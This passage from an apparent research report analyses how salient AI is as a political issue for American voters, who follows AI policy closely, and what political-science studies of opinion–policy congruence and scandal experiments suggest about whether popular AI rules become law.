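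or about 1.4 points. The real rise of one point is smaller than that. A pair of polls would show a statistically significant increase only about three times in ten. To catch it eight times in ten, Gallup would need roughly 4,600 interviews in each month. Researchers could instead combine the four polls before an event with the four after it, but over eight months so much else would have happened that they could not easily say what had moved opinion.

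Large changes are much easier to detect. In interviews on 2–16 February 2026, less than half a percent of Americans named war in the Middle East as the main problem. The war with Iran began that month, and the figure reached 5% in March and 8% in April. The share naming economic problems rose from 16% in December 2006 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. If AI had become a national preoccupation by September 2026, the monthly series would have shown it.

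Gallup's monthly series is therefore good at detecting sudden jumps in concern but poor at measuring slow growth. A rise from 1% to 2% would mean that over two and a half million additional adults considered AI the country's main problem. That is enough people to fill a campaign's mailing list or decide a few close primaries, but the polls would probably miss the change.

### Worry recorded under other headings

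People may describe their worry about AI in other terms. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the *Newsweek* webinar that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, but were not angry about any one thing AI had done. Younger union members in Michigan told him they feared for the careers they were just starting.

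Gallup presumably counted some of these fears under "jobs", but only 1% of respondents named unemployment or jobs in September 2026. Even if all of them had been thinking of AI, adding them to the technology category would bring AI to about 2%. In June, when 3% named jobs, the total would have been between 3% and 4%. Fear of losing work to AI may well be common, but few Americans called unemployment of any kind the main problem.

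Larger categories could include more people whose concerns relate to AI. The 13% who named the cost of living in September may include people who blame data centres for their electricity bills, though the surge in fuel prices since the start of the war more likely explains most of those answers. The 30% who named the government may include some who think it has failed to regulate technology companies. The published percentages don't separate these people from the rest. Gallup could identify them by asking a follow-up question about what respondents had in mind, or researchers could recode the original answers and count every mention of AI, whatever the main category.

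Climate change is a useful comparison because it scores as low as AI. From April to September 2026, "environment/pollution/climate change" stood at 1% every month. But the two issues have very different places in party politics. In Pew's July survey, 44% of adults agreed with the Democrats on environment and climate policy, 30% agreed with the Republicans, and 24% agreed with neither, less than half the share for AI. A score of 1% on the open question can therefore describe either an issue the parties have fought over for decades or one on which they have yet to persuade most voters that they differ.

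### Other countries

Gallup has also asked people outside the United States an open question about their country's main problem. Between March and October 2025, it surveyed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), politics came first in the United States and in only eight other countries. Taiwan was the only place where a significantly larger share of people named politics than in the United States.

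When American surveys ask an open question, AI competes for the top answer with anger at the government, which in most countries is less common than economic worry. A worker in a country preoccupied with jobs and wages might mention AI while explaining an economic worry, and a pollster who recorded only the main subject would file the answer under the economy. AI is therefore likely to have low salience in open questions in other countries too, but more concern about it may go unrecorded there than in the United States.

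The international survey could also partly solve the problem of small samples. In one country's sample of 1,000, 1% is ten people, but across 107 such samples it is more than a thousand. If Gallup recorded AI as a separate answer every year, researchers could track the answer across all the countries, or across Europe, even while few people gave it, long before it became visible in a single national poll.

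### What congressional staff think voters want

Voters' priorities influence legislators through what legislators and their offices believe those priorities are. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey, senior congressional staff chose the three issues they thought would matter most to Americans in the November elections. Of these staff, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI and data centres. Democratic and Republican staff hardly differed on AI, at 7% and 5%. Under Arnold's theory, legislators guess how inattentive voters might react, so an office with this view would see little electoral risk in supporting or opposing an AI bill.

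Staff were about right on prices, but they can misjudge voters badly. Only 5% put voting rights or protecting democracy in the top three. Half a year later, 26% of registered voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll named democratic norms as their top issue, second only to the cost of living. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) likewise reports that clear majorities of both parties' voters called the future of democracy very important to their vote. Congressional offices may also have underrated AI, although the 1% that Cygnal found after the election suggests their guess on AI was close.

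## Who follows AI policy closely

Most voters gave congressional offices little reason to think about AI in 2026, but some people follow it closely in any election year. Miller would count people as part of the attentive public for AI if they were very interested in it, felt very well informed about it and regularly followed news about it. Pollsters do not seem to have asked the same sample all three questions, so estimating the group's size requires combining different polls.

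### A rough count

Self-rated knowledge is the easiest part to measure. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 American adults in March how much they felt they knew about AI. Only 14% answered "a great deal", while 53% answered "just some" or "hardly anything". For *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup asked a looser question, and 70% of adults called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable, a figure further from Miller's test than Quinnipiac's 14%.

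The nearest figure for regular news use comes from a Napolitan News Service (2026) poll of 1,000 registered voters, in which 15% said they followed news of the government's own AI programs very closely. That could understate the share of adults who follow AI policy closely, because the government's own programs are a narrower subject, or overstate it, because registered voters probably follow politics more than other adults do.

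Interest is the hardest to measure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 23% of adults said in June and July that they had heard, read or seen "a great deal" about AI, but people can hear a great deal about a subject without being interested in it. The gap may not matter much, because in Miller's 2016 survey nearly everyone who felt well informed about science was also very interested in it.

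The size of the attentive public then depends on how many of the 14% who feel well informed also follow the news closely. If knowledge and news use were unrelated, 15% of them would, and the attentive public would be 2% of adults. If all of them did, it would be 14%. Both extremes are unlikely, and 2% is almost certainly too low because *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which fits a statistical network to survey answers, found that interest in AI, exposure to it and awareness of it went together. If between a third and two-thirds of the well informed follow the news closely, the attentive public for AI is about 5% to 9% of American adults, or some 12 to 25 million people. Those two fractions are assumptions, and a single poll asking all three questions could show that either is wrong.

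Even this range probably overstates how many people follow AI policy. A student who uses a chatbot every day can reasonably claim to know a lot about AI without having heard of any AI bill. People may also drift in and out of the group. When Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers asked the same people twice, about four months apart, how much they had heard about AI, the correlation between their answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some of this movement is surely measurement error.

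For comparison, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) measured how closely adults follow twelve other subjects. The share following "extremely closely" was 26% for inflation, 12% for immigration, and 9% each for foreign affairs and the federal budget. AI's attentive public therefore seems no larger than the federal budget's.

### The people who do this for a living

If half a million Americans build AI systems, invest in them professionally, lobby or campaign on them, report on them, or advise legislators about them, they make up about 0.2% of adults, or about two people in a poll of a thousand. National polls cannot describe a group that small, but it includes most of the people officials would ask for advice.

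Researchers and laboratory staff have the expertise that Culpepper considers the main source of business power in quiet politics. Staff at the AI companies know about unreleased systems that nobody outside can examine, but their employers have a stake in the rules. University researchers are freer to criticise and often know less about the newest models. Company policy teams and investors have money riding on the outcome, and can pay someone to attend every hearing. (Their election spending is a separate subject.)

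Safety organisations and other civil society groups follow the same bills with fewer people. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate*, such groups lacked the funding and skills for public communication, and many wanted to leave a "technical and jargon-heavy policy bubble". They may know the legislation as well as the companies do but still have trouble explaining it to the public.

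Journalists decide much of what the wider attentive public learns. *Ever heard of ethical AI?* (Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović, 2022) reviews studies of news coverage of AI from before ChatGPT. Companies dominated the stories, and only 4% of the articles in a German study and a British one cited anyone from civil society. Coverage has changed a great deal since then, so this is evidence about how the subject entered the news, not about current coverage.

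Legislative staff read draft bills, but most staffers cover several subjects at once, and few of the senior congressional staff in Punchbowl's survey thought AI would matter much to voters. An aide who doesn't expect the subject to affect votes has little reason to master it and will rely on whoever offers a clear memo.

### People with a direct stake

Other people pay attention because AI affects their children, their income or their neighborhood. Parents are the largest such group. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-country survey in which 52% of parents said they would worry if their child formed a friendship with an AI, and about two-thirds said they would worry if the relationship became romantic. The survey measured concern, but not how many parents had testified, donated or voted on the issue.

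Similarly, workers can be very worried about AI without joining an issue public. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 10% of employed adults, which would be roughly 16 million people, were very concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 6% a year earlier. But in focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, participants cared deeply about jobs and rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

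National polls include too few working artists to report their views separately, so the polls measure other people's sympathy for them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 43% of adults expected AI to be bad for the creative arts and 22% expected it to be good. Artists have professional associations and a specific complaint, that developers trained models on their work without paying. They can pursue that complaint in court without much help from voters.

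Opposition to data centres grew fastest. Between the spring and summer surveys, the share of adults opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, and the share strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%. Because 94% of the summer sample also took the spring survey, changes in the sample cannot explain much of the rise. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. Opposition was also about as common among people who used AI heavily (60%) as among those who never used it (64%). When Quinnipiac University offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A campaign against a data centre can therefore recruit people who like AI, but it may lose them if its leaders start talking about loss of control. Most of the 61% have probably never faced a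 proposal, so the figure describes how people might react to one.

### The Seismic Foundation's segments

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses media campaigns to promote responsible AI, has made the most detailed attempt to find people who might act on AI. It ran the five-country survey to identify groups it could mobilise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* has co-authors from Seismic, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank.

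In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Fifteen of the questions placed two opposite statements at the ends of a scale and asked people where they stood between them. The researchers first merged overlapping answers into a smaller set of independent scales, so that several questions about similar things would not count several times. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the population as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. For a person with scores *x*, the probability of belonging to cluster *k* is

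π*ₖ* N*ₖ*(*x*) / Σ*ⱼ* π*ⱼ* N*ⱼ*(*x*),

where π*ₖ* is the cluster's share of the population and N*ₖ*(*x*) measures how common such scores are within it. Each person went into their most probable cluster. Someone with a 40% chance of belonging to one cluster and a 35% chance of belonging to another therefore counts as a full member of the first, and the borders are softer than the names suggest.

The researchers settled on twenty clusters, using a criterion that penalises needless complexity, and singled out five. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) calls these "tinder-dry". The paper concentrates on two:

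| | Tech-Positive Urbanites | World Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated size in the five countries | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Who they are | Highly educated, mostly in mid-level white-collar jobs | More affluent, slightly older, socially progressive |
| Main worry about AI | Their own jobs and finances | Future generations, warfare, politics, climate change |
| Political habits | Protest much more often than average | Vote at high rates, sign petitions |

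The two groups together make up about a tenth of adults in these countries. Members of the first are keen on AI, more willing than average to let it manage their money, and twice as likely as average to think it could soon do almost all of their job. World Guardians mostly feel safe at work, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI, the highest share of any segment.

These people are predictably worried and politically active, because the researchers chose the five clusters whose members were more concerned about AI, or felt more exposed to it at work, and were more inclined to civic action. The survey adds an estimate of how many people combine those traits and a description of who they are. The estimate is rough because the researchers gave every country equal weight in forming the clusters, although the United States has almost nine times as many adults as Poland, and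 because a group of 4% is only about 80 people in a national sample of 2,000.

Stated willingness to act is weaker evidence than it seems. Saying in a survey that you would sign a petition takes almost no effort, and researchers who check answers against official voting records regularly find that people exaggerate how often they vote. People who think of themselves as good citizens may exaggerate more, and both of these segments contain many such people, which could distort how the groups rank. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend tracking donations and membership of campaign groups, which would be a much better test. Their experiments on which messages motivate people also rely on stated intentions.

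Seismic's forecast has not done well so far. In July 2025 its founder, Sander Volten, said that AI was "about to break into the mainstream" as a public concern. Concern grew, but salience hardly changed, at least in the United States. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Yet more than a year after Volten's forecast, very few Americans named AI in answer to Gallup's open question. Futurion (2026), a Swedish follow-up with Seismic, found Swedes more pessimistic than people in the original five countries, although the year between the surveys may account for some of the difference.

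A second segmentation, Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, applied cluster analysis to 1,400 Californians in spring 2025. Its designers concluded in *Mapping California's AI Tribes*, published by Tech Policy Press, that attitudes to AI did not line up neatly with party, age or income. If that holds elsewhere, campaigners cannot identify a World Guardian from the age and address on a voter list.

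### How the attentive differ from everyone else

No poll has described the attentive public for AI as a whole, but people who feel they know a lot about AI, or have heard a lot about it, are a reasonable stand-in.

| Group (2026) | Feel they know "a great deal" about AI (Quinnipiac, March) | Have heard "a great deal" about AI (Annenberg, June–July) |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 14% | 23% |
| Youngest group | 22% (born 1997–2008) | 34% (aged 18–29) |
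| Oldest group | 3% (born 1928–1945) | 11% (aged 65 and over) |
| Democrats | 15% | 25% |
| Independents | 15% | 20% |
| Republicans | 9% | 21% |
| Four-year degree | 16% | not published |
| No four-year degree | 12% | not published |

Feeling well informed about AI varies far more with age than with education, the opposite of what Miller's work on the science-attentive public would suggest. Adults born since 1981 are about half of the adult population but nearly three-quarters of those who feel they know a great deal about AI. Education matters more at the other end of the scale. Among people without a degree, 25% said they knew hardly anything about AI, compared with 9% of graduates. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so the people who feel best informed about AI are not the ones candidates fear most.

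People who feel they know a lot about AI also have stronger feelings about it. Half of those who felt they knew a great deal were very concerned about AI and 12% were very excited, compared with 31% and 3% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. The first group contains only about 200 people, so the 50% could be off by about nine points, but the gap in concern is too large to be chance. Heavy users of AI were more optimistic than non-users. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be good for the country and 29% expected it to be bad, compared with 9% and 54% of non-users.

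Graduates see about as much danger in AI as other people but are more willing to accept it. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. Among graduates and among people with a high school education or less, about 48% thought AI very or extremely risky for society. But 61% of graduates supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 39% of the less educated group. Support was also above average among people who followed news about the politics and ethics of new technologies.

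Professionals' views are much further from the public's. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared an August 2024 survey of 5,410 American adults with a survey of AI experts based in the United States. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. On AI in daily life, 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned, while 15% of experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited. The public has become more negative about AI since then, so the gap may be wider now, unless the experts have too.

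Experts and the public had similar views on regulation. Both wanted more personal control over AI and worried more that government would do too little than too much. An official who consulted only experts would therefore be roughly right that people want rules, but badly wrong about how much risk or disruption they would accept in return for AI's benefits. Decisions such as how strict a testing law should be, or whether a data centre is worth its noise, depend on how much people would accept, and this is where the views of the few who follow AI closely are least representative of everyone else's.

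People with the least money are also the least likely to feel able to join the discussion. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 24% of adults in households earning under $50,000 said they knew hardly anything about AI, three times the share in households above $200,000. In fifteen German surveys from 2020 and 2021, Kieslich and colleagues found that most people had not thought about AI at all, and that people with less education were less likely to have thought about it. They argued that the people most likely to be harmed by unfair AI systems were especially unaware of the danger.

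When Quinnipiac University (2025) asked Americans whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 5% said yes, 37% said no, and 54% said they did not know enough to say.

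## Statistical studies of whether policy follows public opinion

Legislators could still represent people who never follow AI policy by adopting the rules those people tell pollsters they want. Political scientists have studied how often legislators do this by comparing opinion polls with the laws governments later adopted. Most of the evidence comes from American policies on subjects such as abortion, marijuana and the minimum wage. Larger majorities get the policies they want more often, but in many cases even majorities of seven in ten do not.

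### Matching polls to laws

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with state law on 39 policies in every state, nearly 2,000 cases. The policies covered abortion, education, elections, gambling, gay rights, health care, immigration and law enforcement.

Lax and Phillips had to estimate opinion in each state, because few pollsters ask the same question in all fifty and a national poll of 1,000 people includes only one or two from Wyoming. They used a method called multilevel regression and poststratification. The researcher first fits a model to national polls to learn how support varies with characteristics such as age, sex, race, education and state. The model then gives a predicted level of support for each type of person in each state, for example white women over 65 with a degree in Ohio. Finally,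 the researcher weights these predictions by census counts, so that estimated support in a state is

Σ*ᵢ* N*ᵢ* θ*ᵢ* / Σ*ᵢ* N*ᵢ*,

where N*ᵢ* is the number of residents of type *i* and θ*ᵢ* is their predicted support. The estimate for a small state therefore rests largely on similar people elsewhere. When true support is close to 50%, an error of a few points can put the majority on the wrong side, so the results are more reliable for lopsided majorities.

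State policy matched the majority's view 48% of the time, about as often as chance would produce. It matched 52% of the time when the majority was at least 60%, and 57% when it was at least 70%. Policy was still responsive to opinion, in that states with more support for a policy were more likely to have it.

*The democratic deficit on salient issues* (Hare and Monogan, 2018), a follow-up study, surveyed opinion in 2014 on seven immigration and health policies from the same list. Two of these policies show that responsiveness and congruence don't always occur together. A majority in every state supported medical marijuana, but 27 states banned it. Opinion still predicted the law well, since 16 of the 18 most favourable states allowed it. A majority in every state opposed bilingual education, and 80% of states did without it, so policy was mostly congruent. It wasn't responsive, because the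 ten states that offered bilingual education included some where opposition was strong and some where it was weaker.

A government can become less representative by responding to changes in public opinion. *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka, 2025) gives an example in which the minimum wage is $11 and the minimum that voters prefer rises from $10 to $11. A perfectly responsive government would also raise the minimum by a dollar, to $12, which is more than voters want. Leaving it at $11 would match their preference.

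To see whether responsiveness and congruence agree in practice, Matsusaka took 33 state laws passed between 1998 and 2020 that opponents had forced to a referendum, which showed how each legislator's district voted on the same law. Of 4,192 roll-call votes, 66% agreed with the district's majority, compared with the 50% that random voting would produce. Matsusaka calculated both measures for each law in each chamber and found that a chamber's responsiveness explained less than 1% of the variation in its congruence. North Dakota's senate had the highest responsiveness, on a 2015 law allowing corporate dairy and pig farms, yet only 36% of its members voted with their districts.

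The 66% is much higher than Lax and Phillips's 48% partly because Matsusaka counted only votes on laws that passed. A popular bill that dies in committee has no floor vote to study, but Lax and Phillips counted the missing law as a failure to follow the majority. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to whether popular AI rules will become law.

### Policies that get more attention

Lax and Phillips measured salience by counting how often the *New York Times* mentioned each policy. Policies with more coverage were more responsive to public opinion and matched it more often. But Lax and Phillips compared different policies at one point in time, so the well-covered policies may have differed from the rest in some other way that explains the result.

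Hare and Monogan followed the same seven policies from 2008 to 2014. Newspaper coverage rose by 26% for the immigration policies and 35% for the health policies. In Gallup's polls, the yearly peak in the share of people naming immigration as the country's most important problem rose from 11% to 17%, and the peak for health care rose from 13% to 16%. Average congruence on the seven policies rose from 42% to 52%. The states that moved into line with their majorities tended to be those with the largest majorities.

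That ten-point rise is the best available guide to how much salience might matter, but it is weak evidence. Hare and Monogan had only two points in time and no comparison group of policies whose salience stayed flat or fell. Opinion also changed a lot on two of the seven policies, which can change congruence even if legislators do nothing. Average support for doctor-assisted suicide rose from 49% to 61%, and support for giving public health insurance to the children of a family of four earning $60,000 rose from 36% to 52%. Hare and Monogan attribute the rise in support for health insurance largely to inflation, since $60,000 bought less by 2014.

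A study of business lobbying also links its success to public attention. The political scientist Mark Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had taken a position. According to American Affairs' *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying*, Smith found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Firms across industries unite only on questions that affect them all, and those questions usually interest voters and rival groups too.

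Smith's result fits the theory of quiet politics, in which business loses influence as salience rises. It offers little evidence about a technical rule binding five AI developers, because the Chamber's common positions concern business as a whole. A developer that asks a committee for a narrower definition of "powerful model" may face no organised opposition and no attention from voters.

American Affairs also describes a study in which Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors examined nearly a hundred randomly chosen lobbying issues in Washington. They found almost no relationship between the money on each side and whether policy changed, partly because rich and poor groups often joined the same coalition and partly because existing policy was hard to change. That difficulty helps companies that want no new rules.

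### Whose opinions count

To test whether policy follows some people's opinions more than others', Martin Gilens collected poll answers on 1,779 policies proposed from 1981 to 2002. He estimated support for each among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page then put average citizens, affluent citizens and organised groups into one statistical model. Average citizens' views had almost no independent effect. Affluent citizens had almost twice the effect of business groups, which had about twice the effect of mass-membership groups.

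Rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it harder to read the result as evidence that the rich rule America, the claim it became famous for. Across the proposals, support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles has a correlation of 0.94. If both groups support a bill and it passes, its passage doesn't show which group legislators were following.

Bashir (2015) argued that Gilens and Page's statistical test can greatly underestimate the influence of people in the middle. Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, compared outcomes instead in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). He argued that policy ends up about where it would be if officials followed the middle class and ignored the affluent, because the proposals one group likes most are usually the ones the other likes most. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy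 by Coincidence”* (2015), objected to this as a defence of American democracy, because people in the middle have no power of their own if they get what they want only when richer people want it too.

Enns responded in *Reconsidering the Middle* that even when the median and the affluent disagree, policy matches the median's preferences almost as often as those of the affluent. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), also questioned the model behind Gilens and Page's 2014 result. Matsusaka summarizes these critics as finding that congruence was about the same for rich and poor, if not higher for the poor. Gilens and Page's claim was about responsiveness rather than congruence, so the two sides were partly measuring different things.

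Enns (2026) has since challenged the responsiveness result itself in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*. Gilens had tried to separate the groups by studying only proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns argues that this choice produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

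| Type of proposal | Support among low earners | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent like it more | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Affluent like it more | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Low earners like it more | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Low earners like it more | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Within each type of proposal, 20 points more support among low earners goes with a 10-point higher chance of adoption. When we combine all four rows, this link disappears. The chance of adoption is 30% whether 30% or 70% of low earners support a proposal, and it also averages 30% for proposals in between. Adoption still rises steadily with support among the affluent, from 20% to 40%. A researcher who looked only at the combined rows would conclude that officials ignore low earners.

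The same figures would appear if officials followed only the affluent, so they do not prove that low earners have influence. They would also appear if officials gave both groups equal weight and proposals that the affluent prefer passed more often for another reason, such as costing less. Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot show whether policy responds more to one income group than another. When he analyzed the public as a whole, policy change did follow its preferences, even after he accounted for the positions of business and mass-membership groups.

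In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, objected to Enns that people had always understood "politicians listen to rich people" as a relative claim, which could still be true. But Gilens originally made a much stronger claim, that policy was "virtually unrelated" to what low- and middle-income citizens wanted, and Enns's result for the public as a whole is evidence against it.

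None of this research measures the influence of billionaires. A family at the 90th percentile of income earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The founders and main investors of AI companies are far richer, so we can't infer their influence on AI policy from Gilens's finding or the work of its critics.

### Opinion also reacts to policy

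Opinion does not stay still while officials respond to it. Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), compare the public to a thermostat and the government to a furnace. When people have less of a policy than they want, they ask for more. Officials then provide more, and the demand falls as policy gets closer to what people want. In symbols,

R = P* − P,

where P* is the level of policy people want, P is the level they have, and R is how much more they ask for. Soroka and Wlezien compared polls with government spending in nineteen policy areas across the United States, Britain and Canada. The public adjusted its demands as spending changed, and governments responded to the public. The strength of both effects varied with how salient the subject was and how each country divided power between branches and levels of government.

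When a poll asks whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, it measures R, the gap between the level of regulation people want and the level they think they have. If people want AI rules at level 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and think they have level 3, the gap is 4. If a new law then raises the level to 5, the gap shrinks to 2, and fewer people tell pollsters they want more regulation, although nobody has changed their mind about the right amount. An industry group could mistake this fall for a backlash against the law.

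Public opinion can work like a thermostat only if people notice what the government has done. If few voters hear about a new law, most will go on asking for more rules. Pollsters could test this by asking the same question before and after a law passes and comparing people who have heard of it with people who haven't. Soroka and Wlezien's evidence may also be a poor guide to AI regulation because it concerns spending, which has a clear level that rises or falls, while a testing rule can be strict on paper and weak in practice.

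### Who led the early debate about AI in Congress

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, studied whether members of Congress followed the public's attention to AI before ChatGPT. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), he collected 4.9 million public posts on Twitter with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to find the posts and articles that treated AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, then looked at how their weekly numbers moved together.

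In weeks when public posts were one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about AI 22% more than usual. A similar rise in posts by Congress went with only 2% more posts from the public. Schiff fitted a second model that included the newspaper and predicted each week from the previous two. In that model, the public again appeared to lead Congress, and accounted for about a tenth of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

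The public's lead held for innovation, where the rise was 20%, but not clearly for ethics (13%) or competition (4%), where the estimates could be due to chance. During these years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI posts to about half, but only from 5–6% to 8% of the public's posts. Members of Congress probably picked up the subject elsewhere, perhaps from academics and campaign groups.

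The result for ethics is less certain than it looks. Congress as a whole averaged only two posts a week about AI ethics, so a modest public influence would be hard to detect. Outside events could also have prompted the public and members of Congress to post at the same time. Posts are much easier to produce than laws, so any influence on posts may not extend to legislation.

People who posted under #AI in 2018 were probably interested in AI and often worked with it, which puts them closer to the attentive public than to the general public. Schiff cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics that found the general public did not lead Congress's priorities. His own finding is consistent with that if members of Congress were following a small, business-minded group of enthusiasts.

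### What a 70% majority for AI rules would predict

Suppose 70% of adults in every state support a law requiring developers to test powerful AI models for safety. If Lax and Phillips's figure of 57% applied, 28 or 29 states would have such a law. That is almost certainly too high, because the figure combines majorities that want a new law with majorities that are content without one, which get their way whenever the legislature does nothing.

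For four of the seven policies in Hare and Monogan's data, majorities in at least 44 of the 50 states wanted their state to adopt something.

| Policy in 2014 | Average support across states | States whose policy matched the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring employers to check workers' immigration status | 86% | 38% |
| Medical marijuana | 74% | 46% |
| Lower tuition fees for children of undocumented immigrants | 63% | 34% |
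| Doctor-assisted suicide | 61% | 22% |

Support for the four policies averaged 71%, and states matched their majorities 35% of the time. At that rate, 17 or 18 states would adopt the testing law. Four policies are too few for a reliable forecast, and the most popular of them did worse than medical marijuana. Still, about a third is a better starting estimate than 57% of the chance that a state will adopt a new policy its majority wants.

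Even a third may be too high for the next few years. Medical marijuana took eighteen years to reach the 46% in the table, starting with California in 1996. Immigration and health care were also much more salient than AI. At their peaks in 2014, 17% of Americans named immigration as the country's main problem and 16% named health care, while about 1% have named the category that includes AI. If salience increases congruence, as Lax and Phillips concluded, popular AI rules should do worse than these policies until more people pay attention to them.

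The 70% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Lax and Phillips matched each law to a poll question about that policy, but many AI polls ask about "guardrails" or "regulation" in general. Support for a particular bill may be lower, especially after companies have campaigned against it. Matsusaka warns that small changes in wording can greatly change poll results. Voters in his sample repealed 45% of the laws their legislatures had passed.

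Press coverage would also be a poor measure of salience in studies of AI policy. A search of the *New York Times* archive gives one national count for each subject, which cannot show that an issue is salient in Virginia and obscure in Vermont. For AI, the count would also include stories about product launches, share prices and chess programs, which put no pressure on state legislators.

Even if coverage and congruence are strongly correlated, coverage may not be the cause. Reporters write more about a bill when legislators are about to pass it, so the approaching law may produce the coverage. Politicians also lead opinion. Pew found that about half of adults agree with neither party on AI, so party leaders have room to change their supporters' minds. If the leaders took opposite sides, the 70% majority could break up before any legislature voted. Field experiments avoid this problem because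 researchers randomly choose which legislators learn what voters think.

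## Experiments on citizens and legislators

When researchers choose at random who reads a news story or receives a poll, any later difference between those who got it and those who didn't should come from the story or poll, or from chance. Political scientists have run such experiments on citizens to learn what makes them want regulation and care about it, and on legislators to learn whether voters and campaigners can change what they do. Few of these experiments concerned AI, and most measured the effect of a single article, email or poll.

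### Reading about a scandal

The theory of quiet politics predicts that companies lose influence when a scandal makes a technical subject interesting, as Enron's collapse did for accounting. Culpepper and colleagues tested whether scandals have this effect on individual voters. They used the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the public learned that a political consultancy had obtained private information on up to 87 million Facebook users through an app.

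In March 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States about their politics, their anger at big technology companies and the rules they wanted for those companies. Ten days later it invited the same people to a second survey, and about 72% came back, leaving 3,986 people, or roughly 1,000 in each country. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to read a long article about the scandal, modelled on press coverage in their own country, and the others to read a neutral article about a retailer, such as Office Depot for the Americans. They ran two surveys because answering political questions just before reading an article can change how people read it.

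Everyone then answered questions on five-point scales. Four statements measured support for regulating technology companies. Two of them mentioned a drawback (less freedom to publish information, or fewer inventions like the iPhone), which makes the scale more demanding than most of the 2026 poll questions about AI guardrails. The measure of salience was how important regulating big technology companies was to the respondent personally, the kind of importance that defines an issue public. Respondents also rated how likely they were in the coming year to protest, sign a petition, contact a representative or look for more information about technology companies.

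In all four countries, people who read about the scandal wanted more regulation than people who read about the retailer. The gap was 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. The researchers had not expected any effect in the United States, where the companies have their headquarters. Salience rose more, by 0.44 points across the four countries and by 0.55 in the United States and France. A rise of 0.44 is equivalent to 44 in every 100 readers moving up one step on the scale while the rest stay where they were.

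Readers on the left and the right reacted alike. Culpepper and colleagues say this is because all parties usually condemn corporate scandals and few voters have settled views on technology rules. Like opinion on Facebook, opinion on AI is unsettled, with about half of Americans agreeing with neither party on it. But the researchers make an exception for scandals about politically active chief executives, whom voters already see as friends or enemies. That exception could easily apply to an AI company.

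| Link | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scandal article and support for regulation | Up in all four countries | Random assignment |
| Scandal article and salience | Up 0.44 points | Random assignment |
| Scandal article and anger | Up 1.58 points | Random assignment |
| Scandal article and willingness to act | Up overall, but clearly only in Germany and the United States | Random assignment |
| Anger and the other outcomes | Angrier readers scored higher | Correlation |
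| Rising salience and rising willingness to act | Moved together among readers | Correlation |

The researchers could randomise the article but not readers' anger. To estimate how much of the article's effect passed through anger, they used one model to predict anger from the article and another to predict each outcome from anger. The estimate is accurate only if nothing else made people both angrier and more supportive of regulation. Careful reading could do both, since people who read every paragraph learn more than people who skim, and probably get angrier too.

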